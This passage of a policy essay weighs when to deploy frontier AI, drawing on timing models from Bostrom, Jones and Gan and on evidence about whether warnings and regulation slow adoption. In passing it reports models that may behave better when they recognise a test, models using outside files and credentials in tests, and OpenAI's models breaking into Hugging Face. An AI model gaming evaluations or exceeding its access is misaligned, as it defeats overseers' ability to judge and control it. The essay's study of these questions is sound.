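A company faces a similar choice when it decides whether to publish a model's weights, since it can't take them back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing 100 units of benefit, and a 10% chance of being dangerous and doing 500 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 40 units on average. Waiting a year reduces the benefit of a safe model to 90 units. If the company learns during that year whether the model is safe, and publishes it only if it is, waiting is worth 81 units on average. If the company learns nothing and publishes anyway, waiting is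 worth 31. The option value is the difference between 81 and 31, which is 50 units.

Waiting gives the better average result, so the company doesn't need to be especially afraid of risk to choose it. But it should publish at once if it expects to learn nothing, or if a year's delay would lose more than about 56 of the 100 units. The option value of waiting is also smaller for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it.

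The land in Fisher's example is still there after the government waits, but a patient may die while a company waits. That loss is permanent too, so irreversibility alone doesn't justify delay.

### A simple timing rule

Delaying deployment has option value because researchers can find out whether a system is dangerous. They can also use the time to make it less dangerous, and a simple model shows how long that is worth waiting for.

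Suppose a launch either ends nearly all disease or kills everyone. Before the launch, people die at a yearly rate *m*. The launch risk starts at *p* and falls at a rate *g* as safety work continues, so that after *t* years it is *P* = *p*e^(−*gt*). A person's chance of living to see a safe launch is

e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*).

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor, because the person may die in the meantime, and raises the second, because the launch becomes safer. The proportional loss is *m* a year and the proportional gain is *gP*/(1 − *P*). The chance is greatest when the two are equal, which gives

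*P* = *m*/(*m* + *g*).

If the risk starts above this level, the best wait is ln[*p*(*m* + *g*)/*m*]/*g* years. Otherwise it is best to launch at once. The table uses a starting risk of 20% and a death rate of 0.025, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life.

| Rate *g* | Fall in launch risk each year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait | Chance of living to see a safe launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
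| 5 | 99% | 0.5% | About 0.7 years | 98% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.8% | About 2.9 years | 89% |
| 0.05 | 5% | At once, because 20% is already below 33% | None | 80% |

Very fast and very slow progress in safety work both favour an early launch. If progress is very fast, researchers finish most of the work quickly, and if it is very slow, people die during a delay that hardly improves safety. With these numbers, no rate of progress justifies waiting more than about 3.2 years.

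An upfront risk assessment usually takes weeks, and a wait that short is much easier to justify. About 60 million people die each year. Even if a launch would end all death immediately, and each day of testing delayed it by a day, a six-week test would lead to the deaths of about 7 million people, or 0.09% of humanity. On average, the test would save more lives than that if it lowered the chance of everyone dying from 1% to 0.9%.

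The rule gives no value to the years people live before the launch or to the lives they would have without one, and it ignores everyone not yet born. It also assumes that safety work removes the same fraction of the risk every year, which is unlikely, and that no rival launches first.

### Bostrom's surgery patient

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a fuller version of this model that counts years of life. He considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

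Bostrom first compares launching at once with never launching. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years of life, which is more than the 40 they would have without it as long as *x* is below 97%. This is why he compares the launch to surgery rather than Russian roulette. The cut-off depends heavily on how much life the launch would add. If it added only 20 years, people could expect (1 − *x*) × 60 years, and the cut-off would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the cut-off would be 67%.

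When Bostrom allows for waiting, his formula gives almost the same answer as the simple rule, about 2.9 years for a starting risk of 20% and a *g* of 0.5. He then changes his assumptions one by one. People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because the extra centuries matter less to them. So should people who value the first extra decade more than the hundredth, as most people probably do. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Waits of more than a few years are still rare in his results, and mostly require a very high starting risk and safety work that is neither very fast nor very slow.

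Waiting suits some people better than others. By the simple rule, with a *g* of 0.5, a person with five years left to live should want a launch at once, even at a risk of 20%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 3.6 years. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

Bostrom's main advice comes from a version of his model in which the speed of safety work changes over time. Until developers have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once it exists, researchers can study it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore expects safety work to progress very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and then more and more slowly. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan, "swift to harbor, slow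 to berth", is to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

He also adds safety tests to the model. The system's true risk could be any of seven levels between 1% and 99%, all equally likely at first, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A single pass lowers the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%. Developers should launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, rather than fix a date in advance.

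Testing of this kind improves the expected outcome in Bostrom's model, though he warns that it is useful only if decision-makers let the results change their plans. The tests in his model are also more reliable than real ones. An AI system that recognised a test and behaved better during it would pass too often, so a pass would lower the estimated risk by less.

Bostrom doesn't claim that his models justify any particular policy. He thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading company uses up part of its lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but he puts the current lead at only a few months. A government pause could last longer, but it could also become permanent, push the work into secret military projects, or let computing power build up so that progress is explosive when it resumes.

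### Whose future counts

Bostrom's model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay, such as three years. It converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The rates differ because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the lower rate, the best wait in the 2.9-year example becomes about 5.1 years.

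A more basic objection is that the calculation leaves out future people. Bostrom does this deliberately and says he will leave their interests to later work, but the omission largely determines the answer. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should replace the death rate with the yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction. The last column of this table uses an invented figure of 0.1% for that chance. The starting launch risk is again 20%.

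| Rate *g* | Best wait at Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) | Best wait at today's death rate (0.8%) | Best wait for humanity's survival (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 years | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.5 | 2.9 years | 5.1 years | 9.2 years |
| 0.05 | None | 7.4 years | 46 years |

When safety work is slow, the answer goes from launching at once to waiting for nearly half a century.

A count of remaining years also leaves out some of what people alive today want. Many want their grandchildren to have long lives or humanity to continue, and some wouldn't want to live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replies that people love their parents as well as their children, and that parents would gain from an earlier launch, so concern for relatives may roughly cancel out. This reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue.

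Even a modest willingness to sacrifice for later generations has a large effect. At Bostrom's death rate and a *g* of 0.5, if people would give up a tenth of their own chance of reaching a safe launch, they would wait about nine years instead of three. The risk at launch would then be about 0.2% instead of 4.8%.

Bostrom notes that the launch risk could also mean the share of the population that dies. Under the 97% cut-off, it would then be worth killing 96 out of every 100 people so that the other four could live for 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would reject this, even setting aside Häggström's complaint that nobody has asked for their consent. This suggests that people don't want to maximise average life expectancy regardless of the consequences, which also casts doubt on using that goal when everyone faces the risk together.

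### More wealth or more years

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. He supposes that for each year AI is used, consumption grows by 10% and there is a 1% chance of extinction. He calls his extinction figures "completely made up".

Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

growth rate > extinction risk × *v*,

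where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of ordinary spending. In the United States *v* is about 6, because economists put the value of a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so *v* rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer. Under a standard assumption called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should then use the AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefit of extra money falls faster (a risk aversion of 2, in economists' terms), they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%,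 they should stop immediately in both cases, because 2% × 6 is already more than 10%.

With a risk aversion of 2 or more, money can add only so much wellbeing, so even infinite wealth wouldn't justify a large risk of extinction. The value of a longer life doesn't level off in the same way. When Jones assumes that AI also lowers death rates, people may again accept a large risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. Assuming a realistic degree of risk aversion, they find that a planner acting for humanity might give up AI that could do all economically valuable work, unless the extinction risk could be reduced to zero. They also find that even a low risk would justify large spending on safety. But economists estimate risk aversion mostly from ordinary choices, such as how people save or insure themselves, which don't involve a risk of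 extinction.

Mistakes in the calculations can also matter. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to pauses. According to a correction in August 2025, the original program could return an answer that was better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Once the program was fixed, some pause was best in certain cases.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

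The timing models mostly assume that people learn as time passes. But some knowledge comes only from use, as Wildavsky argued, and this can reverse the advice. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes two papers that reach opposite conclusions for this reason. According to Gan, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that society should adopt a technology gradually when it learns about the risks over time, while Joshua Gans found that faster adoption is generally better when people learn from adoption itself. Jones adds that in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it can be best to delay adoption if some of the harm is irreversible.

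An invented example shows when Gans's conclusion is likely to hold. Suppose a medical model makes a dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 uses, and hospitals stop using it as soon as they notice one. At 100 uses a day, they find the fault after about 100 days, and at 10,000 uses a day, after about one day. Roughly one patient is harmed either way, but with heavier use, work on a repair can start about three months sooner.

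But if it takes 30 days to withdraw the model everywhere, the slow hospitals can expect 0.3 further victims and the fast ones 30. Learning from rapid adoption works well only when people can respond quickly, and it can't work at all for a fault that kills everyone the first time.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it can't scale back down. It learns both by scaling up and by waiting. The company leans towards risk because it ignores some of the harm to others or keeps an unusually large share of the gains.

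They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the company can scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace that would be best for society, given what it knows, and adjusts it as new information arrives. The company may always go slower. If it does, it has probably learned something worrying, and since it is keener on expansion than society is, society should welcome its caution. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know everything the company knows.

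Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that no rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the company has learned and however strongly it leans towards risk. They also proved that, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters because a company that expects a rule to change may behave differently to influence the next one.

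The result favours a limit that changes with the evidence over a fixed cap or a permanent ban, and it gives some support to Amodei's idea of pacing. But it doesn't establish what pace is too fast, and a regulator would need to be able to measure how far a company had scaled up. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 call for a pause seemed premature in hindsight and that the time for any policy might still be some way off. The following month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and an adaptive limit should change in response to that kind of information.

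### Gan's plan to learn first

Gan's second November paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), models the period between an AI that can do all of a software engineer's work and one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. In the model, a regulator wants to promise that the risk in any month will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival could catch up in about that time.

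The company has a growing stock of computing power, which it divides between customers, safety research and the development of stronger models. Under a plan Gan calls learn-then-replay, it does only safety research for the first year, then develops models as it would have at full speed, but one year later.

The delay means this development takes up a smaller share of the company's computing power. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the company has four times as much. Development that would have taken half of its computing power now takes an eighth, and in the most cautious version of the plan, safety research gets all the rest.

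This version lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months. They therefore lose all the value they would have received in the first two years and 13% of what they would have received over five. The five-year loss looks small only because Gan expects the later services to be much better and more plentiful, and it would still be substantial for a hospital that had come to depend on the company's models.

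The 8% figure assumes that safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan's central estimate. Below that level, the plan would not keep both promises. At the central estimate, the same plan would lower the risk to 2%. Alternatively, the company could do only safety research for 7.5 months and keep serving customers after that. This would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the risk would be 8%.

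Some safety gains don't require any delay. In the paper on allocating computing power, a company takes the extra power for safety research from its customers and still develops new models at the usual speed. This lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, but customers lose about 11.5% of their services during the 18 months.

Gan calls the scenario's inputs "judgments, not estimates", so these results are less precise than they look. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Gan notes that another group of forecasters put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that AI researchers gave still lower figures in surveys.

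How quickly safety research reduces risk is also a guess. The AI Futures Project thought that a system of outside risk assessors and government limits could lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as if it were a 12-month pause, and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later risk. This rate is inferred from the project's estimate and has not been measured experimentally. The scenario also assumes that lessons from weaker models apply fully to stronger ones, that assessors can measure the monthly risk, and that the danger ends when the period does.

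### What the disagreements depend on

Bostrom and his critics disagree mainly about whether to count future people, and more evidence about AI won't settle that. Jones's answers range from accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction to stopping AI immediately, depending on how much people value extra wealth and whether AI would also lengthen their lives. Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans about how people learn about AI's dangers, a question that could be investigated separately for each danger. For example, using AI in medicine would reveal bad diagnoses but might not reveal a model's hidden aims.

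Bostrom would pause late, but an early pause works best in Gan's central scenario. There, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Pausing later helps less because three quarters of the risk comes in the last three months, and the company needs its safety knowledge before then.

Gan's answer changes if researchers learn three times as much from the strongest models as from the first ones and half of their early knowledge becomes useless along the way. The best pause then begins after about nine months and lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. The timing therefore matters much less here than how useful the research is.

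The productivity of safety research has the largest effect on whether delay is worthwhile. Without any safety knowledge, the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If they used all of the company's computing power and worked at the central rate, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole task would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If they were less than 57% as productive as that, no plan could keep both promises.

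If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could raise the chance of catastrophe, because the company would spend longer running models that were already dangerous. In the scenario, holding development to 7.7% of computing power would then raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points, and making researchers use models that were 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points.

People who think safety research is useless therefore have little reason to want the same race at a slower pace. They can accept the launch, as Bostrom's arithmetic would allow at almost any risk below 97%, or refuse it until someone has a better approach, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. Amodei's preference for an extra year or two makes sense only if researchers can achieve a lot in that time.

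Nobody has measured how much safety a delay adds. Comparing successive models gives a rough idea, but the results conflict. Use of outside files and credentials in tests fell by a factor of more than 12 between Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If the real danger fell as much in those few months, a short wait would make deployment much safer. But most of OpenAI's alignment results barely changed between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, after two and a half months of further work. Either comparison could mislead if the newer model was better at recognising that it was being tested.

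A more direct approach would be to train hidden faults into several copies of a model and give them to separate teams, some with one month and others with six. Comparing how many faults each team found and repaired would measure how much the five extra months helped, at least for the kinds of fault that people already know how to create.

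## Whether talk of risk slows useful adoption

Even if a company releases a system on time, people may be too afraid to use it. Voters turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl, and warnings might turn people against AI even without an accident. Daniel Castro objects to governments basing policy on extinction forecasts, but such a forecast could also discourage a patient from asking a chatbot about a symptom.

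Warnings about risk might discourage people from adopting useful AI systems, and rules might discourage companies. But supporters of early assessment expect people to use a system more once someone they trust has tested it well. These claims could all be true at once, so each needs its own evidence.

### What happens when people read warnings

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people read five news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

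Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, and found no consistent evidence for it. In one experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The difference disappeared in a larger repeat of the experiment. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. The published results don't cover whether anyone would use AI less.

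Longer texts can have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The result on testing is less certain, because the questions before and after the reading were different and always came in the same order. If it holds up, warning the public about these risks may make it harder to reassure people with test results.

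At Harvard in March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a public event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. People who choose to attend such an event are unusual, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

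People can change their opinion about humanity's future without changing what they do day to day. Warnings about a particular use of AI are more likely to affect what they do, and two experiments on health advice tested such warnings.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a series of cards explaining the risks of chatbots. Among 500 people, the cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations. About two thirds of those who saw only the disclaimer trusted chatbots more than the average person who read the cards did. Cards written specifically about health lowered trust further but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

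Without the cards, the people who understood AI least trusted it most, so some of the trust that the cards removed was probably misplaced. The cards also changed how people compared chatbots with ordinary web searches for medical questions, but people still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship, a use that can also do serious harm.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, asked 491 people in China about an imaginary health chatbot. Half read a text that stressed the benefits of such systems, and half read one that stressed wrong answers and missed warning signs. The text had a large effect on how risky people thought the chatbot was, accounting for about a fifth of the variation that the other parts of the experiment left unexplained. On average, though, it had no detectable effect on whether they intended to use the chatbot.

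This result is striking because the comparison text promoted the product. But 455 of the 491 participants had already used AI for health information, and newcomers might react more strongly, as they did at Harvard. Participants also had no real chatbot to use or avoid.

Warnings can also improve how people use AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. They picked up less of the AI's bias when they were warned about errors. A doctor who checks a model's answers may use the model as often as one who simply accepts them, and more safely.

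Even campaigners who want the public to worry about AI have struggled to interest people in extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that messages about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rose more when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, a warning about a chatbot's effect on teenagers may deter more users than a warning about extinction.

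### When governments paused a vaccine

The closest real test of a safety pause comes from vaccines. In March 2021, many European countries stopped giving the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. Critics said the pause would destroy public confidence during a pandemic. Most countries resumed about a week later, after the European Medicines Agency reviewed the evidence.

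*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared changes in vaccination between 19 countries that paused the vaccine and 9 that didn't, allowing for vaccine supplies and lasting differences between countries. If the critics were right, vaccination should have fallen behind in the countries that paused.

| Share of people vaccinated | Estimated effect of the pause | Approximate 95% range |
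|---|---|---|
| At least one dose of any COVID-19 vaccine | −0.5 points | −6.3 to +5.3 |
| Both doses of any COVID-19 vaccine | −1.5 points | −4.9 to +1.9 |
| At least one dose of AstraZeneca | +0.6 points | −1.3 to +2.4 |
| Both doses of AstraZeneca | −0.1 points | −0.3 to +0.1 |

The ranges are calculated from the published estimates and their p-values. None of the effects is statistically significant, and the best estimates are small. But the first range includes a fall of six percentage points, which in countries with about 350 million people would mean more than 15 million adults. The study is therefore good evidence that vaccination did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the pause did not reduce it at all.

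People in countries that didn't pause also heard about the clots, so vaccination could have slowed in both groups of countries without creating a difference between them. A poll at the time found that people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to consider the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe than safe.

The following month, the United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days, also over blood clots. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, tracked whether 56,193 unvaccinated Americans said they would get vaccinated. The share who were hesitant or opposed had been rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause. It rose by 0.4 points a day during the pause and then levelled off.

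Some of the earlier rise probably happened without anyone changing their mind. If 60 out of 100 unvaccinated people are hesitant and 10 of the willing ones get vaccinated, the hesitant share of those still unvaccinated rises from 60% to 67%. The trend also differed between groups. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy had been falling but began to rise during the pause.

Both pauses were short, regulators explained them, and people could get another vaccine. An Italian study by Deiana and colleagues, which *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites, found that people switched to Pfizer's. A company that withdraws one AI model for two weeks is in a similar position, since its customers can use an older model or a rival's. The vaccine evidence is much less relevant to a halt of several years. Jain and Lorgelly left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using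 the AstraZeneca vaccine.

### What regulation does to companies

Companies have more reason to fear a law than bad press. For *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than a thousand American managers. They randomly assigned some to read about AI regulation, then asked all of them in how many business processes they would adopt AI in the next year. The average answer was about 3.4.

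In *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications*, Larsen and Lee (2022) found that managers who read about a bill requiring large companies to assess their own AI systems and disclose how they used them planned to use AI in about 16% fewer processes, or roughly half a process per company. This is the best evidence that rules reduce adoption. The bill was fairly close to an upfront risk assessment, although it covered ordinary businesses rather than only frontier developers.

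Reminding managers of existing law, such as the law on negligence and employment discrimination, also had one of the strongest effects. Those managers hadn't learned of any new duty, so thinking about legal trouble seems to be enough to make some of them hesitate. Governments can't remove that deterrent by declining to pass an AI law, because customers and employees can already sue. A clear new rule might reduce that hesitation, though the experiment didn't test this.

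Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* reports that all four texts in the experiment also made managers attach more importance to safety. Managers would have moved two or three percentage points of their AI budgets into planning, mostly from staff training and software purchases. The trade-off between ethics and adoption was greater in small firms, which fits the complaint that rules favour large ones. The texts had no significant effect on adoption in the car industry.

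The managers reported only intentions, and they did so before ChatGPT existed. A manager who says a law would make her cautious may still buy the software when a competitor does.

Google, Meta and Apple each introduced AI products later in the European Union than elsewhere. Google released its chatbot Bard in more than 180 countries and territories in May 2023, but not in the EU until July. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 and in the EU in March 2025. Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones in spring 2025.

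European law therefore delayed products, in one case by about a year and a half. But Google and Meta faced questions about data protection, and Apple blamed a competition law. None was waiting for a safety assessment under the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. These cases show that legal uncertainty can delay products, but not how much delay a test for dangerous abilities would cause. Europeans also went without particular products rather than chatbots altogether, since they could use ChatGPT while they waited.

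Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, after their data-protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal information. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian software developers' productivity fell 8.7% in the first week. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) describes a fairly quick recovery, apparently because people found ways around the block. Over the first working week, the share of Google searches about VPNs, which can hide the country a user is in, was 20.6 percentage points higher than it would have been without the block.

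Taking away a tool that people already use can clearly do damage. An official objection also seems to have done little to put Italians off ChatGPT, since many of them tried to regain access.

Little evidence yet shows how the AI Act has affected people who build on published models. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, 2026) found that explicit references to the law were rare on Hugging Face. Some developers claimed to comply, some passed responsibility to whoever used their model, and others said the Act didn't apply to them. Developers who never mention the law may be ignoring it or complying quietly, and a search of the site would miss anyone who abandoned a project because of it.

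### Whether checks and labels bring people in

In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a large majority said that assurances such as human oversight or independent checks would make them more willing to trust an AI system. However, 66% of respondents already used AI regularly, while only 46% were willing to trust it. Many people will evidently use a product they don't trust if it is free, quick and usually good enough.

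Kislaya Prasad of the University of Maryland surveyed 885 American executives and managers, who strongly supported outside audits for bias, according to Architecture & Governance's *U.S. Business Leaders Address AI Impact and Regulation Sentiments in Recent Survey*. But Bulldog Reporter says the major reasons they gave for not adopting AI were the lack of a clear use for it and a shortage of technical expertise, and an audit wouldn't solve either problem.

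Experiments support assurance somewhat better. In Liu and Zhang's study, half of the participants read that the imaginary chatbot was designed and trained for medical consultation, and half that it was a general-purpose system. The medical description raised people's intention to use the chatbot. The increase was largest, at 0.92 points on a seven-point scale, among those who had read about the risks and then seen a favourable report from earlier users. When the earlier users were disappointed, the description made almost no difference to people who had read about the risks.

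This is the most encouraging result for people who want to combine warnings with reassurance. Someone who knows that a chatbot can miss a heart attack has reason to care whether it was built for medicine. But the label described the chatbot's purpose, and no independent tester had vouched for it. The readers in Hou and colleagues' study, who had lost confidence in safety testing, might not have believed a tester.

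Labels raise trust more easily than they improve judgement. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which trustworthiness labels increased people's trust in AI and their intention to use it. They also cite a study in which certificates raised trust before people had tried a system but made them less vigilant. A weak safety test could also make customers less vigilant if they trust it too much.

Developers also often fail to provide the information people need to judge their models. Zhou and colleagues cite a count in which only 17.4% of model information pages on Hugging Face had a completed section on bias, risks and limitations.

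No study has yet followed real customers to see whether an independent safety assessment makes them use an AI system more. A hospital group could test this by introducing the same model in all its hospitals and giving the assessment results to half of them, chosen at random. Counting how often doctors used the model and how often they caught its mistakes would show whether the assessment results increased useful adoption or only trust.

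### More users and new bans in 2026

AI became more popular during a year of unusually loud warnings about its risks, with user numbers for OpenAI and Google's Gemini app each growing by roughly half. OpenAI said on 29 September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from just over 800 million for ChatGPT the previous October. Alphabet said a month later that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

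Businesses had adopted AI widely before the year's main warnings. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, and 69% of businesses reported using AI.

These figures rule out a mass exodus of users, but they don't show whether warnings deterred anyone. Without the warnings, ChatGPT might have had 1.25 billion weekly users, 50 million more than the published total. Usage could also have grown despite the warnings because models improved, prices fell, and Google could promote Gemini through its other products. OpenAI published its figure only three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, too soon to show much of a response to it.

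Worry about AI and use of it can also rise together. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. The share who had ever used ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to 34%. Using AI might make some people worry about it, or both might have risen because AI became more widespread.

School restrictions seem to suggest that talk of risk does slow adoption. Education Week reported that the two largest American school districts announced limits on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Warnings that AI could cause human extinction appeared the same month, but the timing alone doesn't show that they led to the restrictions.

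But both districts had blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its launch, long before those warnings, because they worried about cheating and inaccurate answers. New York dropped its first ban after a few months. Separating the effect of the warnings from schools' own reasons for restricting AI would require a comparison with similar districts that heard the same warnings.

It is also unclear how much useful adoption the bans prevent. A Stanford review that Education Week described in November found that only 52 of 1,686 papers were studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did their work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Pupils could lose a lot from a ban on a good tutoring program, but perhaps nothing from a ban on having a chatbot write essays.

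An AI company could settle much of this by showing a warning to a random half of its new users and comparing how many in each half still use the product three months later. It could also compare what the two groups use it for, because a warning may be working as intended if it stops people asking for drug doses but not for recipes.

### The charge that danger sells

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that warnings about AI advertise it. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and repeats a technology's exaggerated sales claims.

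Hou and colleagues' experiment is a rough test of whether frightening articles advertise AI's abilities, and it suggests they don't. If they did, readers should have come away expecting more of AI. But there was hardly any change in a combined measure of whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, and whether people would prefer it to them. Readers did think worse of AI's effect on society.

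Warnings about risk reach more than ordinary readers, however. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking, a bank's security team could reasonably have taken the warning as a recommendation, and investors might too. Sales after the wider release of Claude Fable 5 in June wouldn't show whether the warning slowed or encouraged adoption, because customers were also getting a better model.

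The journalist Reed Albergotti suggested another commercial motive that September in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026). He proposed that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. If he is right, a company could call for a slowdown partly to spend less.

If these warnings were meant as advertising, though, they have also harmed the companies. The nonprofits that sued in November quoted Amodei's estimate of the danger against his company, and subscribers sued over the executives' support for a slowdown. OpenAI also gave up a planned release when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that only wanted to look powerful could have published impressive test scores without mentioning extinction.

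A warning can be both good for sales and true, as Epoch's review of Mythos Preview showed. Outsiders can check a claim about hacking ability against the model's performance. They have no similar way to check an executive's estimate of the chance of extinction, so the executive's motive matters more in that case.
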